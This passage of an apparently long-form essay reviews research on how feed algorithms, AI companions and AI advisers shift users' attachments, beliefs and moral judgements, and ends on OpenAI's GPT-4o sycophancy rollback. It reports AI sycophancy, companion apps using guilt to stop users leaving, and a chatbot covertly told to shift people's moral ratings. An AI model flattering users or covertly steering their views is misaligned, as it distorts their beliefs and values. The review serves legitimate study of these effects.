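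Both groups had been using the algorithm before the study began, so the study compared people who continued with people who stopped. Finding no difference between them therefore doesn't show that the algorithm had never affected anyone's politics. Suppose earlier exposure had moved everyone by an amount E, and a share p of that movement remains after some weeks without the algorithm. The two groups would then differ by (1 − p) × E. If E is 0.12 standard deviations (SD) and 90% of the movement remains, the difference is 0.012 SD. Guess and colleagues had an unusually large sample and could detect effects on affective polarization of about 0.03 SD, so even they would have missed a difference that small. If all of the movement remains, the difference is zero however large E was.

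The same result would appear if E were zero, so the Meta study is not evidence that the algorithm had an effect. Testing whether switching the algorithm on has an effect requires a group that starts without it, which the X experiment had. The same test might give a different result on Facebook and Instagram, which differ from X in their owner, their algorithms and the amount of political content they carry.

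The formula gives a rough estimate of how much switching off X's algorithm reverses. The interval for switching off allows a reversal of at most about 0.03 SD, a quarter of the 0.12 SD change that switching on produced. If long-standing users had originally moved as much as the people who switched on, at least three quarters of their change would have remained after seven weeks with the algorithm off. This is an assumption, because nobody measured those users before they first saw the algorithm.

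### Restoring the setting, the feed and the person

An off switch, like the one the EU has proposed for addictive features, restores only a setting, which takes one click on X. The user still follows the accounts she added while the algorithm was on, so the posts and people she encounters don't go back to what they were. The X experiment also found no sign that users' opinions and priorities went back after the algorithm was switched off.

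A person's information environment is easier to restore than their values, because a platform can keep a record of it. It could save Hanna's follow list when she turns the algorithm on and offer it back when she turns it off. But she might not want the old list, because she chose to follow the new accounts and may by then consider them the best thing in her feed. If the company did nothing unless she asked, as with the two sales rules, the new list would stay.

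Even getting her old list back would not restore the old conversation, because the people on it may have changed what they write. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the Meta study could not capture how algorithms change the posts that users produce. Switching off the algorithm for one person leaves it running for everyone else. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models the chronological feed across a whole debate and finds that it consistently reduces segregation between the sides, an effect visible only at that scale. A rule that applied to the whole platform might therefore restore something that switching off one user's algorithm cannot.

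It is still unclear whether people's earlier opinions would return if their earlier feed were restored. Gauthier and colleagues point to studies that paid people to leave Facebook, which also cut them off from the accounts they followed. In one such study in 2018, leaving reduced a measure of political polarization, which suggests that some opinions depend on continued exposure. But about half of that reduction came from a question about which news people had recently seen, and feelings towards the two parties did not change significantly.

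A direct test would turn the feed algorithm on for seven weeks and then off, and restore the old follow lists of a random half of the participants. If only that half returned to their earlier opinions, the new follows were sustaining the change, and a saved list would be a useful remedy. If neither half did, the change no longer depended on the feed, and even a complete account reset would not reverse it.

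## Four weeks with an AI companion: wanting it more while liking it less

The X experiment surveyed people only at the start and after seven weeks, so it could not show when their opinions changed. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tracked people much more closely in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The team, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants rated the chatbot after each conversation and answered questions about their attachment to it every Friday.

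Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure people get from something, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may keep returning to a machine he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues tested whether an AI companion could also separate wanting from liking in ordinary users.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot at one of five levels of friendliness. Half the participants talked about their feelings and personal lives, and the other half debated UK policy. Half also had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, but this made little difference to the results. Another 1,506 people had a single session, and most answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the long trial or the single session, so comparisons between those two groups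 are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

### Setting how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship

Everyone used Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model from Meta. Such models convert text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and process them through a series of layers to produce the next word. The researchers assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it, and used them to train a steering vector, which is another list of numbers. Adding this vector to the activations at one layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely.

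Multiplying the vector by a number first controls the strength and direction of its effect. The study used five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. At +1 the chatbot was at its warmest and would joke, express emotion and claim to have had experiences of its own. At 0 it was ordinary Llama, and at −1 it was cold and formal.

A written instruction to be warm or cold has a similar effect, but a user can undo it by asking for a different style. When the researchers simulated such requests, models given written instructions moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than 0.25. Without that stability, participants could have made a cold chatbot friendly by asking it to be.

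Attachment peaked at a setting of +0.5, while the warmest setting, +1, put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model matched a setting of 0.28, slightly closer to that peak than to neutral. A rule that banned only extreme displays of affection would still allow the setting that produced the most attachment.

### Liking slipped while distress at parting rose

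The main results use scales from 0 to 100 and compare the two warm settings with the two cold ones. After the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging. By the twentieth, that advantage had shrunk by 62%, to about 4 points. Slightly more than half of this change came about because people liked the cold chatbots more over time, with ratings rising 0.19 points per session. Ratings of the warm ones fell 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, so people still liked them nearly as much as they had at the start.

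Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it to measure wanting. Distress ratings were 6 points higher for the warm chatbots. They rose by 1.92 points a week across all settings, and somewhat faster at the warmer ones.

Perceived understanding, meaning how connected to the chatbot and how well understood people felt, instead fell by 1.70 points a week across all settings. It was 10 points higher for the warm chatbots, but it also fell faster at the warmer settings. Friendships between people lose their novelty too, but we would expect friends to feel better understood as they get to know each other.

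At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so those who said goodbye weren't paid for the extra time. Of the participants, 44% said goodbye, and their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 for the others. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session, which suggests that politeness was not the only reason.

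Many users of the coldest chatbot also said goodbye, though, so goodbyes did not clearly distinguish the warm chatbots from the cold ones. Some seem to have regretted it, since 15.8% at that setting felt more negative towards the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

Using the chatbots for a month had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health, which the researchers measured with standard questionnaires on anxiety, depression, loneliness, wellbeing and social connection. Users of warm and cold chatbots differed by 0.00 SD in emotional health and 0.04 SD in social health, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Warm chatbots improved people's mood straight after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than cold ones did, but this effect faded over the month.

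People who discussed their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 SD. Comparison with the single-session group suggests that the policy debates helped a little and the emotional conversations had no effect, so the difference may reflect a missed benefit rather than harm.

### The 23% whose liking and wanting split

Because averages can hide people who moved in opposite directions, Kirk and colleagues estimated each participant's trend in liking (how likeable and engaging they found the chatbot) and in wanting (separation distress). They then sorted people by whether each trend rose or fell.

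| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The largest group came to both like and want the chatbot more. Another 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency. That label is rather strong for the measure, since a slight rise in wanting and a slight fall in liking were enough to qualify, and none of these people received a diagnosis.

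The pattern also appeared among users of the cold chatbots, so the increase from warmth is the more informative figure. Epidemiologists express such increases as the "number needed to harm", the number of people who must be exposed to a risk for one more person to be affected. It was 23 for a warm chatbot compared with a cold one, and 11 for a warm chatbot with emotional conversations compared with a cold chatbot with policy debates. The published odds ratios imply that warmth alone raised the share of users with this pattern from about 21% to 25%, and that warmth and emotional conversations together raised it from about 18% to 27%. That combination is closest to how people use companions outside a laboratory.

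### When to hold a review

A review in the first week would take place when the system is most appealing. If Hanna had used her companion on the trial's schedule, her 14-day right to withdraw under EU law would have expired after about ten sessions. On the fitted trend, a warm chatbot would still have had nearly 8 points of its 11-point advantage at that stage, and most of the rise in distress would not yet have happened.

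Waiting for distress creates a different problem, because the trial cannot separate the effect of four weeks' use from the effect of the approaching loss of access. Distress rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. On the last Friday, the statement about conversations being "finished this week" also meant something new, because they were finished for good. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to end access after one week for some people and after four for others, giving both groups the same notice.

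A user's attachment may therefore look modest while access seems secure. A rule triggered by high distress might take effect only when the service was closing or changing, too late to prevent the attachment. A short planned break could reveal the attachment sooner, but it would also upset some people.

Each week, participants rated their chatbot on a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend", and they rated the warm chatbots 14 points closer to "friend". That gap was already there at the end of the first week and did not change significantly afterwards. A company that first surveyed its users after a week would record their shifted view as the starting point, so the baseline has to come even earlier.

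People who already have an AI companion may follow a different course. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited users of two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI, and had 110 of them chat once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot built for the study. Each week, participants rated the chatbot on 22 measures they had already used to rate their own companion.

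The gap between the two widened on 16 of the measures in week 2 and generally narrowed from week 3. Attachment, on a 7-point scale, was 0.30 points lower for the study chatbot in week 1, 0.79 lower in week 2 and 0.24 lower in week 4. A single review in week 2 would have taken place when these users were least attached. But only 84 people remained by week 4, and those who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to leave. The study chatbot was as far behind in week 4 as in week 1 on one measure, how troubled users would be if they had to stop using it.

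Both studies ended after about a month, but they suggest that the result of a single early review depends heavily on the week and the user. It would be safer to hold several reviews and compare the user's answers each time with those given before the first conversation. The conversations in these studies were too short to trigger the reminders that New York, California and China require after two or three hours of use.

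### Why a user's satisfaction is a poor trigger

A rule triggered by a drop in satisfaction would be easy to run, because a company already collects ratings. In the four-week trial, it would have flagged the 41% of participants whose liking fell, but nearly half of them were losing interest in the chatbot anyway. Wanting grew in 56% of this group, compared with 77% of participants whose liking rose. So, if anything, a drop in satisfaction was a sign that wanting was less likely to be growing.

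High satisfaction doesn't prove that all is well either. In the study, 93.2% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed taking part, so most of those with the dependency pattern must have enjoyed it too. Hanna would also give her companion a good rating in December, when she no longer minds seeing less of her friends.

Some of what people rate highly is agreement. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes a study that retrained five models to sound warmer. The warm versions were about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when users expressed distress. Kirk and colleagues saw the same tendency in their own model. Its score on tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. They point out that companies typically train models on preferences from single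 conversations, when warmth appeals most.

A more useful survey would ask separately how much a person enjoys the companion and how much she would miss it. Even then, a change of 2 points a week on a 100-point scale is hard to detect in one person's answers. A review on a fixed date happens whether or not anyone detects the change.

### What companions do for loneliness

Many people start using an AI companion because they are lonely, and it can help. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites an experiment by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues in which talking to a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Feeling heard explained part of the improvement. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, in *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026), that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. But he warns that it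 leaves users vulnerable to whatever the company does next, as they were when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

The benefit looks smaller over two weeks. *Can AI fix loneliness?* in The Indian Express describes a University of British Columbia trial with 300 new students. Students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day for 14 days became 9% less lonely, while those who texted a supportive chatbot became 2% less lonely, the same as those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Ruo-Ning Li, one of the researchers, said people feel better right after a chat. That fits the brief improvement in mood in the four-week trial, and probably explains much of the disagreement between studies that measure loneliness immediately and studies that measure it later.

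Companions may also be less habit-forming than their reputation suggests. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with a companion or play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But the same paper describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to users' farewells with emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt. Commercial companions may therefore be harder to leave than chatbots in a controlled trial.

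An earlier four-week trial, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in 2025, linked heavier use of ChatGPT to more loneliness. According to Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT*, the trial had no control group, and the effects were worse for participants who already trusted the chatbot and tended to get attached to people. NDTV's *Man Reveals Talking To ChatGPT 8 Times A Day* quotes the trial's finding that voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence at first, compared with text chatbots, but lost this advantage at high levels of use. Lonelier people may have used ChatGPT more, so the trial is weak evidence that it made anyone lonely.

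The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has the same difficulty. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Three quarters of that group were still using the app. People who had used it most intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, and they later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves.

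Sustained use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing, mainly because heavier users spent less time with people in person. But the researchers measured use, time with people and wellbeing in the same second survey, so unhappy people with little company may instead have turned to the app.

### What a break can undo

Kirk and colleagues did not follow participants after the four weeks, so nobody knows how long the wanting lasted. They found that a single session had no effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship a month later. So someone who leaves after one conversation probably needs no further remedy, but we cannot assume the same for someone who leaves after twenty conversations.

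Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness, and people saw more of other people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after everyone had gone back to using AI. Participants said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI, and some of those contacts may have continued.

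This is encouraging for rules that impose a pause, because people benefited without giving up the system permanently. But most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and companion users might react quite differently to a break. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad* notes that the effect was smaller than the trial was designed to detect, that more people dropped out of the one-day group than the 14-day group, and that general psychological wellbeing did not change.

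A company could also make a companion less warm without ending access. Participants who started with cold chatbots gradually came to like them more, so people would not necessarily abandon a cooler companion. But no one in the trial switched from warm to cold, and people who have lost a warm companion may resent its replacement.

### How far attachment is a change in values

Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accept that these bonds can matter to people but conclude that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. Even if the studies had shown attachment, it would not necessarily be value drift.

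Wanting a companion more while enjoying it less is closer to a habit that persists against a person's values than to a change in those values. Such a person may well agree that she should use it less, and a pause would help her do what she already thinks is right. People who both like it more and want it more are harder to classify. They have come to care about something new, which fits part of the definition of value drift, but the same is true of anyone who makes a friend. The change is more worrying if the companion displaces people they used to care about, though the four-week trial found no effect on social health.

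Two other results are more closely related to moral views. Seeing a chatbot as a friend could change what a person thinks she owes it, since people have obligations to friends but not to tools. Four weeks with a warm chatbot also raised belief that AI systems really are conscious by 4.9 points compared with a cold one, though most participants still didn't think of them as conscious. A single session had no detectable effect on this belief a month later.

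That is a change in factual belief, but it has moral consequences. A person who thinks a chatbot can feel pain has a reason not to insult it or let a company delete it, even if her principles about suffering haven't changed.

Kirk and colleagues did collect more direct evidence about values by having participants discuss a moral dilemma with the chatbot each week, but they plan to publish those results separately. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested moral judgement using a chatbot with hidden instructions to push people's ratings of immoral acts up or down. The changes in their ratings were still present two weeks later.

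## AI advisers and moral judgement: 1.5 million conversations and the experiments beside them

People bring ordinary AI advisers their own quarrels, job offers and feelings of guilt. Unlike the chatbot in that experiment, these advisers have no hidden instructions to change anyone's moral views. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025.

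Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so they were studying their employer's product, and they used Anthropic's models to sort the conversations. The other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, were at the University of Toronto. The team published the instructions it gave the models, but the conversations are private, so outsiders cannot check the ratings against them.

### Rating conversations for what they could distort

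The researchers give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts her beliefs. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment when she cares more about the forest, which distorts her value judgement. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her position, which distorts her action. The researchers define values as guiding principles that hold across many situations, so a distorted value judgement is the closest of the three to value drift, though a person can make one such judgement without her principles changing.

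A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for distortion. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls prescriptions and knows more than the patient, and so could override the patient's wishes, whether or not the doctor ever does.

A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For value judgements, "mild" means that a user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion but keeps her own authority. "Moderate" means that she regularly uses the AI as a judge of right and wrong, and "severe" means that she systematically hands over moral judgement to it. On a test set that people also rated, the model's ratings were within one level of theirs more than 95% of the time, though on a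 four-level scale this still allows a fair amount of disagreement.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

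The model flagged moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

In the conversations flagged for value judgements, users typically asked whether they were in the wrong, or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Nearly all of these users had asked for a judgement, and few disputed the answer.

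### What a single transcript leaves out

Privacy rules limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they could not link one person's conversations and therefore could not observe value drift. Someone who asked Claude one question about her marriage could look identical to someone who asked a similar question every night for a year.

Each of Hanna's chats about her brother would probably have been rated mild, because she asks for an opinion now and then and makes up her own mind. The main figures count only moderate and severe cases, so they would miss her whole year, just as a step rule would.

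Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual distortion, and found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. Some users, for example, had sent a message Claude drafted and then came back to say it didn't sound like them. The researchers found no such signs for value judgements in the December sample, but warn against reading much into this, because the user would have had to recognize the harm and mention it in the same conversation. A person whose values have drifted is especially unlikely to do that.

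The researchers argue that repeated instances compound. Someone who acts on distorted beliefs, or on values that are not her own, changes her circumstances in ways that reflect the distortion. Over time her life may suit her real values less and less, perhaps without her realizing it, as people can lose themselves in a relationship for decades. In Hanna's case, a curt message to her brother might lead him to stop ringing, and she would then have fewer occasions to care about him. The researchers connect this compounding to the society-wide argument about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over their roles.

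That seems plausible to me as a mechanism, but it is an argument, and nobody in the study measured it.

### More flagged conversations, and users who liked them

To look for a trend, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

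The cause of the rise is uncertain. It roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it continued over several months, and one would expect a new model to produce a sudden jump. Personal topics became more common, but that doesn't explain the whole rise, because the flagged share also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Better models may also have given people fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of the rated ones.

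Users gave a thumbs up to flagged conversations more often than to conversations in general, for all three kinds of distortion. They also approved more often than average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was much lower when a conversation contained signs that the user had judged or acted against their own values, probably because those signs were often expressions of regret. As with companions, ratings can therefore miss a change that the user has come to accept.

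High approval doesn't prove that Claude persuaded anyone. Someone who wants a firm answer may be pleased to get one, and we don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Companies often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which reply people would like best. This could lead assistants to produce more of whatever users approve of, including replies that disempower them. Sharma and colleagues tested one preference model on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite an assistant to take over the user's judgement. When the preference model chose among up to 32 replies from Claude, it selected disempowering replies about as often as they occurred anyway. So it did little to encourage or discourage the behaviour.

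### Five minutes with a chatbot told to persuade

In an experiment, unlike in a log of conversations, researchers know what each person thought beforehand and can measure whether those views changed. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong asked 53 people to read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and then talked to a chatbot for five minutes.

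After four scenarios, the chatbot made small talk on a neutral topic such as cats and dogs. After the other four, it discussed the scenario and tried to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if the rating was below 5. The researchers told it never to reveal which way it was trying to shift the rating and to rely mainly on questions, such as ones about the pressure the wrongdoer was under or about irreversible harm.

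Participants rated the acts again right after each conversation, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later. The table gives average ratings for the 26 people who experienced all three conditions.

| Condition | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Small talk | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

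The half-point drop in the lenient condition is roughly 0.2 SD, based on how much people in a pilot study differed over a single scenario. The rise in the strict condition is about 0.6 SD. At 0.02 SD a week, Hanna would need about ten weeks to match the smaller shift.

The persistence is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings tend to move the same way whenever people answer a question twice, an effect called regression to the mean. Someone who rates an act 8 in a bad mood will probably rate it a bit lower next time. The small-talk row cannot show this effect because it averages high and low ratings together, so their movements cancel out.

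Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at the small-talk scenarios that participants had first rated above 5. Those ratings did not fall significantly straight after the conversation, which is evidence that the chatbot's immediate effect was real. But two weeks later they had fallen too, without any persuasion. The ratings that the chatbot had pushed down stayed down, but the gap between the two sets narrowed. The paper does not report how large the remaining gap was relative to the two sets' starting ratings.

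The experiment has other limitations. The sample was small and consisted of young adults, about 23 years old on average, recruited at the researchers' university. The chatbot was deliberately persuasive, which an ordinary adviser usually isn't. Because the comparison was with small talk, the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot's hidden aim from the effect of thinking about the scenario for five minutes. Discussion alone might draw extreme ratings towards the middle.

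The ratings also concern particular scenarios, so a participant who becomes more forgiving of one manager has not necessarily changed her view of favouritism. She may not even want him punished less, since the chatbot had no consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

Participants rated the persuasive chatbot and the small-talk one as about equally convincing and likeable. The paper concludes from this that they were unaware of the manipulation. They may have been, but nobody asked them directly, and someone can notice that a chatbot is trying to influence her without finding it more convincing than one that makes small talk.

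### Advice that people act on

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested whether people act on a chatbot's advice, which takes more than changing a rating on a screen. The UK AI Security Institute team recruited 2,302 UK adults, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of this group reported following its advice.

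In a control group that talked about hobbies instead, 59.5% also reported following the chatbot's advice. The 16-point difference is a better measure of the influence of personal advice than the headline figure. Participants were slightly more likely to report following the advice when the chatbot had access to their personal details (77.7% compared with 73.6%).

The researchers also had a language model rate how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse each piece of advice was, and combined the three ratings into one measure of stakes. People followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial advice, and did so in more than 60% of cases even at the top of the scale. Participants chose their own problems, so this is only a correlation, but it gives little reason to think that people slow down on their own when a step would be hard to undo.

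Nobody checked whether participants had done what they reported. Following advice is also weak evidence of a change in values, since someone who books a check-up because a chatbot suggested it presumably wanted to be healthy already. The trial does give some support to the first step of the compounding argument, because a single conversation can lead people to do things that change their circumstances.

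It is less clear that they gained from it. People who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than people who discussed hobbies, and no better by the follow-up. Luettgau and colleagues filtered out potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, so the trial was somewhat safer than ordinary use.

### A warning did not protect people who wrote with a biased assistant

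An AI can also influence someone who has not asked for its opinion. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote about social issues while an assistant, which the researchers had biased towards one side, suggested how to continue their sentences. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the issues included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons.

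In a survey after the task, participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position. Most were unaware of the AI's influence, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also moved people more than reading ready-made arguments for the same side did.

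The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci explains in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised the team because similar warnings have protected people from misinformation in other studies.

One explanation is that people who accept a suggestion write the biased view themselves, and putting a view into words can make a person more inclined to hold it. A warning about misinformation prepares readers to doubt someone else's claim, so it helps less when the claim is in their own essay. But this can't fully explain the shift, which also appeared among people who used none of the suggested text, according to Scientific American. Perhaps just reading the suggestions changed which arguments came to mind.

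The result is a reason not to rely on disclosure in a protective rule. A label telling Hanna that her assistant may affect her views would be cheap and easy to enforce, but this evidence suggests it might have little effect.

Getting people to commit to a view before they see an AI's advice may work better. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers chose a teaching plan for each of several classroom scenarios. Some recorded their choice before seeing an AI's recommendation, while others saw the recommendation first. Those who recorded their choice first were less susceptible to bad advice.

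That gives each consultation its own baseline. Hanna could do the same by writing down what she thinks she owes her brother before she asks. This would protect her from a sudden push, but it would do less against drift unless she also kept and reread the January note.

### From one changed judgement to changed values

These experiments show that a single conversation or writing session can shift a judgement, but not that ordinary advice accumulates into a lasting change in values. For that to happen, the shifts would have to last from one conversation to the next, mostly go in the same direction, and spread from particular cases to the principles behind them.

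Small differences in survival make a large difference to the total. Suppose each week's advice moves Hanna's score by *s*, and a share *r* of whatever has built up survives until the following week. After *n* weeks she has moved *s*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*), or simply *ns* if everything survives. With *s* at 0.02 SD, a year's advice gives these totals:

| Share surviving each week | Total after 52 weeks |
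|---|---|
| 100% | 1.04 SD |
| 98% | 0.65 SD |
| 90% | 0.20 SD |
| 50% | 0.04 SD |

At 90%, she stops moving well before the year ends, and a baseline rule with a threshold of 0.5 SD would never fire. No one has measured the figure for moral advice. The Hong Kong result suggests it may be high, but that result covers only one kind of rating over two weeks, and regression to the mean may explain part of it.

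The total change also depends on whether the advice keeps pushing in the same direction. If each week's effect lasted but was equally likely to push Hanna either way, she would typically end the year only about 0.14 SD from where she began. A chatbot with hidden instructions pushes consistently because someone told it to. An ordinary adviser might do so by accident if it has a habit, most likely flattery. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which advice that sided too readily with the user reduced people's intentions to behave considerately in a conflict. An assistant that always took Hanna's side would push her away from her brother each time she asked for advice. But the paper also cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

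Some studies have found effects that grow with repetition, though not effects on values. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy and then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and over many trials their own judgements became more biased. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang found that repeated exposure to content with the same slant shifted opinions and voting preferences by increasing amounts. Their experiments used deliberately biased simulated platforms, so the slant never varied as it would in ordinary advice.

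The trial by Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, came closer to everyday use. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants' views of the AI's competence, its usefulness and their closeness to it changed mainly with repeated exposure, and much less with whether the chatbot had information about them. But the trial had no group that didn't talk to an AI, and its questions were about AI and advice. To find out whether values change too, researchers would have to ask people the same moral questions before they start using an AI adviser and again many months later, and put those questions to similar people who don't use one.

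## GPT-4o: what happened when a provider reversed a change users had grown attached to

Companies change how an AI adviser talks to people without waiting for such studies. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. By May 2025, the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. It reversed one update within days. It later withdrew the whole model, brought it back after protests, and then retired it for good.

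### The update that lasted four days

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o over two days, Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see there was a problem. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

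The cause was how OpenAI had trained the update. In this kind of training, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the process makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so checking them one at a time could miss their combined effect, which is also the weakness of a step rule.

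People usually give a thumbs up shortly after reading a reply, before they can know whether the advice was good. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI's tests before release did not correct for this. It ran the model through fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. But OpenAI had just trained the model partly on users' approval, so a test that relied heavily on approval was likely to favour a flattering model. No test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but it had not made that research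 part of its release checks.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the users' ratings, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

### Only the company had a decision point

Only OpenAI knew that a release was planned, could compare the new version with the old one, and could stop the update. Users who opened ChatGPT that Saturday got different advice from a model with the same name. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

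A protective rule could therefore be triggered by a release, even though users make no single decision that could trigger it. The company would have to delay the update until it had tested for flattery and reliance, using the previous version as the baseline, and keep that version ready in case the tests missed something. OpenAI has voluntarily promised part of this. It said it would treat problems with a model's personality as grounds to block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and that it would sometimes try new versions on volunteers first.

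The company would also need to compare new versions with the one it first launched, so that the baseline doesn't keep resetting. Even then, a release rule catches only changes in the product, so it would miss changes in Hanna if her companion stayed the same all year.

OpenAI also promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but not with changes they have come to accept.

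### Removal, return and retirement

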